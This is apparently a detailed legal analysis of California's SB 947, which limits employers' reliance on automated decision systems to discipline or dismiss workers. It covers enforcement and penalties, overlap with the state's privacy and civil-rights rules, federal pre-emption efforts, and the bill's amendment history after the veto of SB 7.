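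### Showing that the employer used an ADS

The burden shift helps only after someone has shown that software played a part. Ruiz may have more evidence of this than she realizes. A warning letter that quotes a rate of 52 items an hour suggests that a system calculated it. Colleagues may have seen the rankings on a screen, and a manager may have forwarded a screenshot. Current and former California employees also have a right to inspect personnel records about their performance, which may include the scores.

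The commissioner can also subpoena records, such as the vendor's contract, the system's login history and the manager's messages. But the office must first decide to investigate, and it can easily put aside a complaint with no evidence of software. Ruiz can help by describing what she saw, including the names of any programs and the dates of automatic messages.

Enforcement is harder when the workplace has no record of the software's use. If a manager pastes notes about an employee into a chatbot on a personal phone, the recommendation may exist only in that manager's account. The employee would probably never learn of it, and the company might not either.

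### The stray word "deactivation"

Under section 1526.1(c), the burden of proof shifts once someone shows that the employer used an ADS for "a disciplinary or deactivation decision". But what the employer then has to prove concerns "the disciplinary or termination decision". The mismatch looks like a drafting mistake, because the legislature added this clause on 21 August in the same amendment that elsewhere removed "deactivation" or replaced it with "termination".

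Because the first half of the clause doesn't mention termination, an employer could still argue that the burden never shifts in a dismissal case. The argument is weak because the clause applies to violations of section 1522(b) and (c), which both cover termination, and its second half refers to termination. Dismissing someone for poor work is also a disciplinary decision in the ordinary sense. Courts can correct an obvious drafting error when the rest of a statute makes the meaning clear.

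The argument is stronger for layoffs. If software ranks 300 staff and the company lays off the lowest 40 to save money, nobody has been disciplined, and the commissioner would have to rely on the clause's purpose instead of its wording. The legislature could fix this with a one-word amendment before July 2027. The stray word doesn't bring gig workers under the act, because the clause enforces duties that protect only employees.

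### What a violation costs

The civil penalty is $500 "per violation". Earlier drafts set the penalty at $500 without saying "per violation", and the Senate labour committee's staff suggested adding the phrase to clarify how the penalty applied. The legislature added it in June.

The act doesn't define a violation. Suppose a company dismisses 40 employees based on a score, without a review or a notice. If each dismissal counts as one violation, the penalty is $20,000. If the missing review and the missing notice count separately, it is $40,000. The second reading seems better, since the two duties are in different sections and an employer can breach one without breaching the other. If ten of the 40 then ask for a description of their data and the company refuses, the refusals could add $5,000.

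These sums are small for a large company. If a proper review and notice take 40 minutes per employee and a manager's time costs $60 an hour, complying would cost $1,600 for all 40 employees. A company that considered only money would expect to save by ignoring the law if it thought the chance of a $20,000 penalty was below 8%, or the chance of a $40,000 penalty was below 4%. This comparison understates real companies' reasons to comply, because they also worry about publicity and legal bills, and the review might keep them from dismissing good workers. But the comparison shows how much the act's deterrent effect depends on the chance of an investigation.

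Under section 1526.1(d), the commissioner or a prosecutor who goes to court can also seek "temporary or preliminary injunctive relief, including punitive damages", along with reasonable legal fees and costs. An injunction may matter most to a large employer, since a court could stop the employer from using a system for discipline until it sets up a review. Legal fees could easily exceed the penalties in a small case.

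The reference to punitive damages is confusing. These payments are meant to punish serious wrongdoing, so they can't be a form of injunction. California courts also generally award them only to someone who has suffered actual harm and can prove malice, oppression or fraud. The wording dates from an earlier version of the act that let workers sue for damages. The legislature then deleted that right and renumbered the subdivisions, so the reference to actions under "subdivision (a) or (b)" now means actions by the commissioner and prosecutors. It is unclear what damages these officials could claim, or who would receive them. An employer that knowingly faked reviews should take the risk seriously, but punitive damages are unlikely in an ordinary case.

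### Whether employees can sue under the act

The chaptered text does not give employees an express right to sue. Section 1526.1 names only the commissioner and public prosecutors as enforcers. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, states that the bill "does not provide for a private right of action".

The legislature removed the right to sue from the bill on 16 June, but some summaries say the act includes one, among them GovBuddy's and an article by the news site Forkast written before the governor signed the bill. The Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026) also includes the right, but it was correct when written for a hearing on 10 June.

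An employee could argue that SB 947 implies a private right to sue. In *Lu v. Hawaiian Gardens Casino* (2010), a card dealer tried to sue under a Labor Code section on tips. The California Supreme Court held that a statute creates a private right to sue only if the legislature showed that it intended one, and it found no such intention in the tips law. The argument is harder to make under SB 947, because the legislature considered a private right to sue and took it out.

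### Indirect routes to court

Employees may be able to sue over the same facts under other laws. No court has decided how any of these laws interacts with SB 947, which does not yet apply to anyone.

**The Private Attorneys General Act (PAGA)** is the most promising route. It lets an employee sue on the state's behalf for civil penalties that the state's labour agency could collect for Labor Code violations. SB 947 is part of that code and sets a civil penalty that the commissioner can impose by citation, so it appears to qualify. The employee must first notify the agency and the employer, and must personally have suffered the violation. Under a 2024 reform, the state keeps 65% of the penalties and the employees share the rest. In the example of 40 dismissals, a $20,000 penalty would give the state $13,000 and each employee $175. The lawyers' fees, which a losing employer has to pay, would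 be a greater incentive to bring the case.

Employers will probably object that the legislature removed private suits from SB 947 and can't have meant to allow them through PAGA. Employees can answer that PAGA claims belong to the state, that PAGA already existed when the legislature wrote the bill, and that nothing in SB 947 excludes it. The employees' reading fits the text better. But the burden shift might not apply to PAGA claims, because it covers actions "brought pursuant to this part" and PAGA is in a different part of the code. CDF Labor Law's note to employers mentions enforcement by the commissioner but not PAGA, so a company that relied on it alone could underestimate its exposure.

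**A claim for wrongful dismissal in breach of public policy** could bring Ruiz much more money, including compensation for distress. The California Supreme Court recognized this claim in *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980), in which an oil company allegedly dismissed an employee for refusing to help fix petrol prices. The policy must be fundamental, well established, and set out in a constitution, statute or similar source, and it must benefit the public as well as the employee. An employee dismissed for complaining to the commissioner has a good claim, because the public has an interest in people reporting violations.

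Ruiz's claim is weaker if her only complaint is that nobody checked her score. She could argue that SB 947 expresses a public policy against dismissal by software. The employer would reply that the act regulates how employers use software and leaves them free to dismiss workers for no reason. A procedure that an employer can avoid by not using the software is hard to describe as a fundamental right. Even if Ruiz won, she would recover less if the employer showed that it would have dismissed her anyway after a proper check.

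**The unfair competition law** lets private plaintiffs sue over unlawful business practices, sometimes even when the law the business broke gives them no right to sue. They must have lost money or property because of the practice. A court can order the business to stop or to return what it took, but not to pay damages. Ruiz could recover wages she had already earned, but generally not wages she would have earned had she kept her job, so the law is more useful for stopping a practice than for compensating her. It may be more useful to prosecutors, who can seek up to $2,500 per violation under it, five times the penalty in SB 947.

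### What enforcement would cost the state

The legislature's two main cost estimates were for versions of the bill that differ from the signed law. The first comes from the Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026), written for a hearing on 4 May. The labour department had not yet worked out its costs, so the committee used the department's figures for similar bills and expected at least "millions of dollars" a year. It also warned of pressure on the courts, where a courtroom costs about $10,500 for an eight-hour day. The committee was assessing the 22 April version, which allowed workers to sue, so its estimate for the courts allowed for cases that the signed law doesn't authorize. An addendum from the California Legislature repeated these figures for the amendments of 14 May.

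The Assembly Appropriations Committee's more detailed August estimate put the cost to the commissioner's division at between about $600,000 and the low millions of dollars a year, partly offset by penalties. The division expected up to 4,000 complaints a year and thought its costs could reach $5.1 million if it investigated 285 more cases. That is about $17,900 per case, or 36 times the penalty for a single violation, and 285 cases would be only about 7% of 4,000 complaints. The committee put courtroom time at about $1,000 an hour, somewhat less than the Senate's figure implies.

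That estimate was based on the 2 July version of the bill, which no longer let workers sue but still covered independent contractors and required the commissioner to enforce it. The division cited that coverage and the enforcement requirement as reasons for expecting so many complaints. The signed law should lead to fewer complaints, and the commissioner may now decline any of them. Nobody seems to have recalculated the figure. Analyses of the final text repeated it unchanged, including the mention of independent contractors.

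A case about one dismissal will therefore usually cost the state far more than it brings in. The commissioner has a financial reason to prefer cases against employers that dismissed dozens of people in the same way, since one investigation could support many penalties. Someone in Ruiz's position would do better to complain together with colleagues. An employee of a four-person café who has an equally strong case may wait longer or get no response.

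### The Labor Commissioner's backlog

The division's main job is to enforce wage and hour law, and it was far behind on that work before SB 947. The California State Auditor reported in May 2024 that the division had 47,000 unresolved wage claims at the end of the 2022–23 fiscal year. The division often took two years or longer to decide a claim, although state law allows at most 135 days. The auditor mainly blamed a staff shortage.

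These figures are several years old and concern unpaid wages, which the office handles through a separate process, so they don't predict how long a complaint under SB 947 will take. But new complaints will compete with wage claims for money and staff, and judging whether a score was misleading requires technical skills that the division told legislators it would have to hire for. Delay also harms this kind of case more than most, because after two years a manager may have left, the company may have replaced the software, and Ruiz will probably have another job.

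### Costs to employers

The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies argued that SB 947 would impose significant compliance burdens and that "any misstep would lead to costly litigation for even the smallest of employers". In April they added that defending employment claims in California was already expensive, and that the bill would divert money from wages and job creation. Much of the concern about litigation came from the workers' right to sue, which the legislature later removed. The coalition still repeated its sentence about costly litigation in analyses of the final text, where the argument is less persuasive, though PAGA claims could bring back some of the risk.

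The argument about compliance is stronger. An employer must identify which of its tools count as an ADS, train managers to recognize primary reliance, prepare a notice and be able to describe an employee's data. Most of this is a fixed cost, so it is a greater burden for a business that dismisses one person a year than for one that dismisses 400. After the bill passed, the California Farm Bureau still objected in *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) that it regulated "low-risk applications". A small employer can avoid nearly all of these costs by not relying mainly on software to discipline people, which would be little sacrifice for a café owner with four staff.

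The League of California Cities and other local bodies argued that the act would duplicate work for public employers at a time of falling federal support, because union contracts already let their staff appeal against personnel decisions. The Assembly estimated the state's own costs as an employer at an unknown amount above $150,000. It also expected significant costs for local government, which the state would not have to reimburse. A union contract can waive the act, but the same bodies worried that bargaining over a waiver would make essential systems, such as those in hospitals, a subject of labour negotiations.

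Supporters did not respond with cost figures of their own. In the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026), a coalition led by the California Federation of Labor Unions replied that employers could keep using these systems to become more productive, as long as a person checked the decisions that put people out of work. That is a reasonable answer for the signed act, which requires much less of employers than the independent investigation in the June draft. It is also fair to weigh the employer's costs against the worker's. Ibrahim Diallo lost three weeks' pay because no one could reverse a mistaken order, and a 40-minute check costs far less than that. But an employer has to pay for every review, including those that confirm the software was right, so the comparison favours the act only if the reviews find enough mistakes.

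## Other California rules, other states and federal pre-emption

When SB 947 starts to apply in July 2027, California employers will already face two other sets of rules on the same software. The state's Civil Rights Council has applied discrimination law to automated systems since 1 October 2025, and larger companies must comply with the California Privacy Protection Agency's rules on automated decisions by 1 January 2027. The privacy rules may give their employees more information about a dismissal than SB 947 does.

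### The Civil Rights Council's rules

The California Civil Rights Council writes regulations under the state's civil rights laws, and its rules on automated systems mostly explain how existing law applies to newer tools. Using such a system may be illegal if it harms applicants or employees because of their gender, race, disability or another protected characteristic, according to the council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). A puzzle game that draws out information about a disability may also count as an unlawful medical inquiry.

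These rules cover more decisions than SB 947's duties on discipline and dismissal. CalChamber's *California Modifies Employment Discrimination Regulations to Include Automated-Decision Systems* describes a covered system as a computational process that makes or facilitates a decision about an employment benefit. Such decisions include hiring and promotion, and a system that only helps a person make them is covered too. If a biased score contributed to the dismissal of Dana Ruiz, the warehouse packer, she might have a discrimination claim even if the score was not the main reason. She would have no claim under these rules if the only problem was a broken scanner, because that error has nothing to do with a protected characteristic.

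According to Manatt's *California Regulates AI In The Workplace*, the rules apply to employers with five or more employees, including part-time and seasonal staff, if at least one is in California. They therefore don't apply to a café with four workers, though SB 947 does.

Employers must also keep employment records, including automated-decision data, for at least four years. This could help enforce SB 947, which has no record-keeping duty. If the Labor Commissioner takes two years to reach Ruiz's complaint, her score should still exist. But the council's summary doesn't mention notes of a human review, so an employer could keep the score and have no record that anyone checked it.

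Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues, in *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations*, call the final regulations less burdensome than the original draft. The regulations don't require employers to test their software for bias, but a court may consider whether an employer did. An employer that tests a tool by estimating its employees' race could therefore strengthen its defence under the regulations but risk breaching SB 947's ban on inferring protected status.

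### The privacy agency's rules on automated decisions

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) cover technology that processes personal information and replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. They apply to "significant decisions", which include hiring, pay, work assignments, promotion, demotion, suspension and termination. The employment law firm Littler notes that they generally apply only to medium-sized and large for-profit employers. Government bodies and many non-profits are not covered, so a school district has to follow SB 947 but not these regulations.

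A company that lets software make a significant decision has four main duties:

- **Notice before use:** The company must explain the specific purpose, the kinds of personal information that affect the output, and how it will use the output.
- **Opt-out or appeal:** A worker can refuse to have the software make the decision, unless the company offers an appeal to a human who can overturn it.
- **Explanation on request:** The company must explain the software's logic and how it used the output in the worker's case.
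- **Risk assessment:** The company must weigh the risks to privacy against the benefits before it starts. For software already in use when the rules took effect, it has until 31 December 2027.

A company doesn't have to offer an opt-out or an appeal for decisions about hiring, pay or the assignment of work if it uses the software only for that purpose and the software works and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. This exception doesn't cover demotion, suspension or termination. Most companies will probably choose to offer an appeal for those decisions, since an opt-out means running a separate process for everyone who uses it. The person who hears the appeal must consider whatever the worker submits, whereas SB 947 gives workers no appeal or right to be heard.

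The explanation also goes further than SB 947's description of the data. It must let the worker understand how the software turned their information into a result, which may mean disclosing the score. The company can withhold trade secrets and anything that would weaken its defences against fraud. If it used the software on the same person more than four times in a year, it can also reply with a summary for the year. Ruiz received a score every week, so a summary might not show the afternoon when her scanner broke.

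The privacy rules may also help some of the gig workers SB 947 leaves out, because the rules refer to "independent contracting opportunities" as well as employment. A courier cut off by a large delivery platform's software could therefore argue that this was a suspension or termination, and claim a right to notice and an appeal.

The rules allow software to dismiss people by itself. From January to June 2027, a large company can still do this without breaking either law if it gives proper notice and offers a proper appeal. From 1 July, SB 947 forbids automatic dismissal of employees, even if the company offers a proper appeal.

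### Two standards for the human reviewer

A company can avoid all the duties on automated decisions by involving a human properly. The privacy agency's regulations require that person to:

1. know how to interpret the software's output and use it to make the decision;
2. review and analyse the output, along with any other information relevant to the decision; and
3. have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

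If the reviewer fails even one of these conditions, the regulations treat the software as having made the decision. SB 947 sets none of them for its reviewer, but it requires the employer to drop any output the reviewer rejects.

Suppose Ruiz's manager opens her scan log, sees that it matches the score and approves the dismissal. The wording of SB 947 allows this, but the manager has probably failed the privacy agency's test, because the log doesn't record why Ruiz slowed down, which is relevant. The regulations don't specify how hard a reviewer must look, so the company could reply that it had no other information. It would have trouble making that argument if the manager never asked Ruiz.

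Large companies therefore have a practical reason to do more than SB 947 requires. If the manager understands the score, talks to Ruiz, checks the equipment records and can cancel the dismissal, the company owes her no appeal or explanation under the privacy rules. That seems a stronger incentive to investigate than SB 947's $500 penalty. But Ruiz may get a fairer decision and lose her right to learn how the software scored her. The company also makes the first judgment about whether its own review was good enough, an arrangement that worked badly in New York City.

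Ruiz's lawyer might cite the agency's test as a guide to what SB 947 means by corroboration. That argument has a serious weakness, because the legislature knew about the privacy rules, which SB 947 refers to, and chose not to copy their test.

### How the California rules fit together

Sections 1526.2 to 1526.4, which GovBuddy reprints, set out how SB 947 relates to other rules. Under section 1526.3, an employer that complies with SB 947's notice requirements doesn't have to comply with "substantially similar" notice provisions about automated systems in other state laws.

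The exemption has little effect at present. Section 1526.4 keeps the privacy agency's regulations in force for any business subject to California's consumer privacy law, so a large company must still send a notice before using a tool. Section 1526.3 also excludes quotas and "any other automated standards applied to working conditions" from the exemption, so a warehouse must still disclose its quotas. The Civil Rights Council's summary of its rules doesn't mention a notice. The exemption may matter more if the legislature passes another law on workplace software. Even then, a notice that explains a tool before anyone uses it would not obviously be similar to one sent with a dismissal.

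Small employers and public bodies gain the most certainty because the privacy rules generally don't apply to them. A county that dismisses a clerk mainly because of a score has to send only the notice SB 947 requires, unless another law requires a different one.

Under section 1526.2, SB 947 doesn't pre-empt, or displace, a city or county ordinance that gives covered employees "equal or greater protection". Los Angeles could, for example, require the reviewer to interview the employee or to look at evidence from outside the system. The section protects only ordinances for employees whom SB 947 already covers, so a city that wanted to regulate the deactivation of couriers would need another source of authority.

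The table shows how these rules would apply to Ruiz's dismissal in August 2027, assuming that she worked at a large warehouse run by a for-profit company and that her manager did nothing but compare the score with the scan log.

| Rules | Why they apply | What the company owes |
|---|---|---|
| SB 947 | It relied primarily on the score | A human check, a notice with the decision, and a description of her data if she asks |
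| Civil Rights Council | It has at least five employees | A decision free of discrimination, and four years of records |
| Privacy agency | The manager's review probably fails the test of human involvement | Notice before use, an opt-out or appeal, and an explanation if she asks |
| Warehouse quota law | Her target was probably a quota | Disclosure of the quota, and no punishment for missing one that prevents legal breaks |

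If the manager had investigated properly, the duties imposed by the privacy agency would not apply. If the warehouse belonged to a business with four employees, the Civil Rights Council's rules would not apply, and the privacy and quota rules probably wouldn't either. SB 947 would apply in every version where the company relied mainly on the score.

### Whether SB 947 is the first law of its kind

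Going by DLA Piper's survey, SB 947 is the first state law to ban employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss people. Earlier state laws require notice of automated employment decisions or give people a human review of them.

**Colorado** has the law closest to SB 947. In May 2026 it replaced its 2024 AI law, which had never taken effect, with the narrower SB 26-189. The new law applies from 1 January 2027, six months before SB 947. It covers technology that "materially influences" important decisions in employment and several other fields, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an unsigned explainer from October 2026. Companies must tell people when they use such a system. After an adverse decision, the company has 30 days to explain the decision and the system's part in it. The person can then ask to correct inaccurate data and request a human review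 "to the extent commercially reasonable".

Each law is stronger in some respects. Colorado's threshold looks lower than SB 947's "primarily", since a score could materially influence a decision without being the main reason for it. Colorado's right to correct data also has no equivalent in SB 947. But Colorado's human review happens after the decision and only if the person asks, and a company can refuse if review would be commercially unreasonable. Under SB 947, the check happens before the decision, and the employee doesn't have to request it. Through 2029, Colorado also gives companies a chance to fix violations before they face penalties. Neither law gives workers an express right to sue.

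**Illinois** acted earlier with House Bill 3773, in force since 1 January 2026. It forbids employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating in hiring, promotion, discipline, discharge and other decisions. Employers must also tell employees when they use AI for those purposes, even if the AI isn't the main reason for a decision. The law doesn't require a human to check the result. An Illinois employer can therefore let software dismiss people, even if the software is inaccurate, provided that the employer gives notice and the software doesn't discriminate.

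**New York** has acted mainly on subjects other than automated discipline and dismissal. The state passed a law on the largest AI developers, and New York City's Local Law 144 covers only hiring and promotion tools.

California's privacy agency adopted its test of human involvement before McNerney introduced SB 947. The bill adds a ban on relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. A company can't avoid the ban by giving notice, offering an appeal or getting the employee's consent.

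### What the federal government has tried

President Donald Trump began trying to override state AI laws before SB 947 existed. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge such laws in court. The Justice Department launched it on 9 January 2026, according to BakerHostetler's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown*. The order also directed the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws, and the law firm ZwillGen (2025) expected that list by March 2026.

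Under the order, states with "onerous" AI laws would also lose access to the part of a federal broadband programme's funding that is not meant for building networks, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. Such a condition can persuade a legislature to repeal a law, but the law stays in force until repealed.

The order names only one state law, Colorado's. However, Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* says the order could also affect state laws on automated employment decisions. SB 947 fits that description.

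An executive order cannot void a state law by itself. Under the US Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law prevails over conflicting state law, but federal law here means the Constitution, treaties, acts of Congress, and regulations that agencies adopt under powers Congress gave them. An executive order directs the federal government's own staff. Kelley Drye's *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* likewise concludes that the order doesn't pre-empt anything. To stop SB 947, the administration would need a new statute, a valid regulation or a court ruling.

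### Challenges in court

The first court test was in Colorado, where Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 over the state's 2024 law and the Justice Department joined the case. They argued that companies could prevent unequal outcomes only by taking race, sex and religion into account, which would violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Colorado replaced the law in May, before any court had ruled. Addicting Info reported in October that the fight over the remaining provisions was continuing.

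That argument would be hard to use against SB 947. The act doesn't require equal outcomes between groups, and it forbids employers to use an ADS to infer the characteristics that the Justice Department says Colorado's law made companies consider. An employer could argue that the required notice is compelled speech that violates the First Amendment, but courts are usually more tolerant of short factual disclosures. A claim that SB 947 burdens interstate commerce also looks weak, since states have long regulated how local employers treat their staff.

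Existing federal labour law may be a bigger threat to one part of SB 947. In *San Diego Building Trades Council v. Garmon* (1959), the US Supreme Court held that states generally can't regulate conduct that the National Labor Relations Act arguably protects or prohibits. SB 947 bans employers from predicting that workers will exercise their rights and then punishing them. This ban covers union activity, which the federal act already protects. An employer could ask a court to strike down the ban as it applies to union activity. The human review and notice requirements would survive, because they apply whatever the reason for the dismissal and SB 947 keeps its other provisions in force if one is struck down.

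On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement, under which federal rules would implicitly pre-empt a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC "does not have the authority to preempt state law". A policy statement is only the agency's view of the law, and a court could reject it. The proposal rests on the theory, which ZwillGen traces to the executive order, that laws against algorithmic discrimination force companies to alter "truthful outputs". SB 947 stops an employer from acting on a score that its own reviewer has found to be wrong, but doesn't require anyone to alter the score.

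The lawsuits that Broadband Breakfast described on 29 November 2026 concern Colorado. The article covers one advocacy group's campaign, not every case, so there may be a challenge to SB 947 that it doesn't mention. Employers also have months left to challenge the act before it applies to them.

### Bills in Congress

Congress could override SB 947. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The moratorium explicitly covered automated decision systems, so it would probably have blocked a law like SB 947. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025). Manatt's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) reports that Congress rejected the idea again before approving that year's defence bill.

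The 2026 proposals are narrower. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026; GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). SB 947 regulates how employers use software and places no duties on its developers as such.

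The same two representatives are behind the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, the leading bill in late November. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It expressly preserves state rules for "deployers", the organizations that use AI, which include employers that score their staff with it. A company like Amazon that builds its own software could be a developer too, but SB 947's duties to check a dismissal and notify the employee fall outside those three areas.

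Trahan went further on 19 November and called for federal law to set a minimum standard, leaving more protective state laws in place. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which makes a broad moratorium less likely, though any bill would still need to pass the Senate and normally get the president's signature. A rewritten bill could also change who counts as a developer or what the exception for deployers covers, and employers would have to check that wording before assuming that the bill would not pre-empt SB 947.

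## From the veto of SB 7 to the signing of SB 947

Senator Jerry McNerney needed two bills and nearly two years to get a limit on automated dismissal into California law. Governor Newsom vetoed the first, SB 7, in October 2025. The second, SB 947, was initially tougher than SB 7 in several respects, but the final version was weaker in most.

### What SB 7 would have required

McNerney introduced SB 7 on 2 December 2024, with Assembly members Isaac Bryan and Sade Elhawary as coauthors. The Assembly passed it on 11 September 2025, after six rounds of amendment, and the Senate passed it the next day.

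The biggest duty in SB 7's final text, which LegiScan reprints, was to notify workers before using an automated decision system (ADS) for employment-related decisions. An employer would have had to tell every worker whom the system would foreseeably affect at least 30 days before first using it, or by 1 April 2026 if it was already in use. The notice had to cover the kinds of decisions involved, the data and its sources, the system's maker and any quotas the system set or measured. The employer would also have had to keep an up-to-date list of its systems and tell job applicants if it would use one in filling the post.

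"Employment-related decisions" included pay, schedules, tasks and training. A restaurant whose scheduling app met the definition of an ADS would therefore have had to give its waiters notice, even if its managers never used the app for discipline.

SB 7's rules on discipline were closer to those in SB 947. The bill barred employers from relying solely on an ADS. If an employer relied primarily on one, a human had to review the output along with other relevant information, "if any". SB 7 also covered independent contractors, so it would have protected couriers deactivated by a platform. It gave workers no right to sue. One clause required employers to tell workers about their right to correct their data, but no provision created that right.

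### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom vetoed SB 7 on 13 October 2025. He agreed that unregulated systems could harm workers in some cases, but his message, which two of the committee analyses on CalMatters quote at length, raised three objections:

1. **Unfocused notices.** The notice requirements applied to businesses using harmless tools and did not directly address misuse.
2. **Overly broad restrictions.** SB 7 barred employers from using customer ratings as the main input for an ADS. Newsom thought ratings could help to reward good employees, and wanted legislation aimed at specific unfair uses.
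3. **Existing rules.** The California Privacy Protection Agency's forthcoming regulations would partly cover discipline, termination and deactivation. Newsom wanted to see how well they worked before adding a new law.

The first two objections match the bill's text. The restaurant's scheduling notice is a fair example of the first. The second applies because the bill limited the use of ratings in decisions about pay as well as dismissal, so a hotel could not have let software set bonuses mainly from guests' ratings.

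The third objection is less convincing because the agency's rules on automated decisions do not bind employers until 1 January 2027. Assessing them first meant waiting until at least then.

California's legislature can override a veto by a two-thirds vote of each house but almost never does. The veto of SB 7 became final on 2 March 2026, a month after McNerney introduced the bill's successor, SB 947.

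### SB 947 comes back broader

McNerney left the notice before use, the list of systems and the notice to applicants out of SB 947. But he kept the limit on customer ratings and added four provisions that SB 7 had lacked when it passed:

- a ban on "predictive behavior analysis", which the bill defined widely enough to include inferring a worker's personality or emotional state;
- a limit on using data about individual workers to set their pay;
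- an independent investigation whenever an ADS merely assisted a decision on discipline, termination or deactivation;
- a right for workers and their unions to sue for damages, including punitive damages.

The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies complained that SB 947 reversed concessions they had won on SB 7. They cited a ban on predicting behaviour, which the Assembly Appropriations Committee had removed from the earlier bill. Their complaint was reasonable on that point.

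None of the official analyses explains why McNerney added four restrictions to SB 947 after the governor vetoed SB 7 as too broad. He may have wanted something to bargain with, since the legislature later removed or weakened all four.

The table compares SB 7 with three versions of SB 947. The version of 4 June was the last before the large cuts began.

| | SB 7 as passed | SB 947 as introduced | SB 947 on 4 June 2026 | SB 947 as chaptered |
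|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Hiring | Notice to applicants | No notice to applicants | No notice to applicants | No notice to applicants |
| Notice before use | At least 30 days | None | None | None |
| Predictive behaviour analysis | No general ban | Banned | Banned if meant for an employment-related decision | No general ban |
| Pay-setting | No specific rule | Limits on using individual data | Same limits | No specific rule |
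| Customer ratings | Barred as the only or primary input | Barred as the only or primary input | Barred as the only or primary input | No limit |
| Reviewer's duty | Review the output and any other relevant information | Investigate independently if the output assisted the decision | Investigate independently if the employer relied primarily on the output | Corroborate the decision, using the system's own data or other information |
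| Data access | Copy of the last 12 months | Copy, plus the output, supporting evidence and vendor's name | Copy, plus the output, supporting evidence and vendor's name | Description |
| Private lawsuits | No | Yes | Yes | No express right |
| Operative date | 1 January 2026, by default | 1 January 2027, by default | 1 January 2027, by default | 1 July 2027 |

The hiring row needs qualifying because SB 947 at first covered hiring to some extent. Until 16 June, its limit on customer ratings applied to all employment-related decisions, which the bill defined to include hiring. Even then, employers owed applicants no notice.

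### Amendments from April to July

McNerney made the first important concession on 22 April, when he agreed to require an independent investigation only if the employer relied primarily on the software. Until then, a manager who dismissed a call-centre agent over a customer's complaint, but also considered the agent's weekly score from the software, would have had to order one. The Senate's privacy committee wrote that the change was meant to narrow the bill.

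On 14 May McNerney narrowed the ban on predictive analysis to cases where the employer intended to use the result for an employment-related decision. The Senate passed the bill 29 to 9 five days later.

The Assembly amendments of 16 June removed the right to sue and the limits on pay-setting and customer ratings. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the ratings change as a direct response to the veto message. The Chamber had argued that the wording on pay was vague and might stop employers from rewarding their most productive staff, and that existing law already banned discriminatory pay.

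The June version of the bill barred employers from using an ADS to "predict or take adverse action" against workers for exercising their legal rights. On 2 July, the Assembly Judiciary Committee replaced "or" with "and", calling this a clarifying technical amendment. The committee wanted to make it clearer that the ban covered employers who make a prediction and then act on it. But the amendment also narrowed the ban, because either a prediction or an adverse action alone could have breached the June version.

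### Supporters and opponents

The Senate's list of 26 August has 39 organizations in support and 88 against. These totals are a poor measure of each side's strength, since the County of Fresno and its board of supervisors are counted separately among the opponents.

The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the bill. Unions of nurses, teachers and firefighters supported it, as did the Electronic Frontier Foundation and TechEquity, a group that campaigns on the technology industry's effects on workers. The Teamsters union also backed it, although it is not on the list of registered supporters. McNerney told the committees that "AI must remain a tool controlled by humans" and argued that employers could keep their software as long as a person took part in critical decisions.

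The Chamber and TechNet, a technology trade group, led the opposition. Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, hospitals, school boards and the League of California Cities also opposed the bill.

The Chamber's coalition argued that SB 947 would have a "chilling effect" and make it harder to develop tools that combat bias. The argument has some logic, because managers have favourites and software that applies one measure to everybody might treat people more evenly. If each use of such software brings new duties and possible penalties, employers may buy less of it.

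The Judiciary Committee's staff accepted that well-built software might be less biased than people, but replied that the bill still let employers use it, even as the main basis for a dismissal, if a person found some supporting evidence. They added that software learns from data that people produce. In a test they admitted was unscientific, they asked ChatGPT for a job application letter for a Latina lawyer. It suggested that she mention being the first in her family to graduate from college, a detail they had not provided.

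The point about continued use is the better reply. One stereotyped letter does not show whether ChatGPT is more biased than a typical manager, and the staff conceded that nobody knows for sure. In the parts of its letters that the committees quote, the coalition names no anti-bias tool that anyone would have abandoned. Its concern applies more strongly to the ban on inferring protected status, which could hinder testing software for bias.

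Both sides used fraud detection to make their case. The Chamber wrote that banks use predictive systems to assess fraud risk, and that these systems also catch dishonest employees. The union federation cited Teramind, a monitoring product that it said could flag workers as likely thieves because of their debts or spending habits.

A system that flags an odd transfer detects something an employee may have done, while one that flags a large debt predicts what the employee might do. The early drafts did not distinguish between the two. A ban limited to predictions of future misconduct would have met much of the Chamber's objection and kept the protection that the unions wanted, but the legislature eventually dropped the ban. An employer that dismisses someone mainly because of a debt-based flag must still have a person corroborate the decision. Confirming that the debt exists should not be enough,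 since debt is not evidence of theft.

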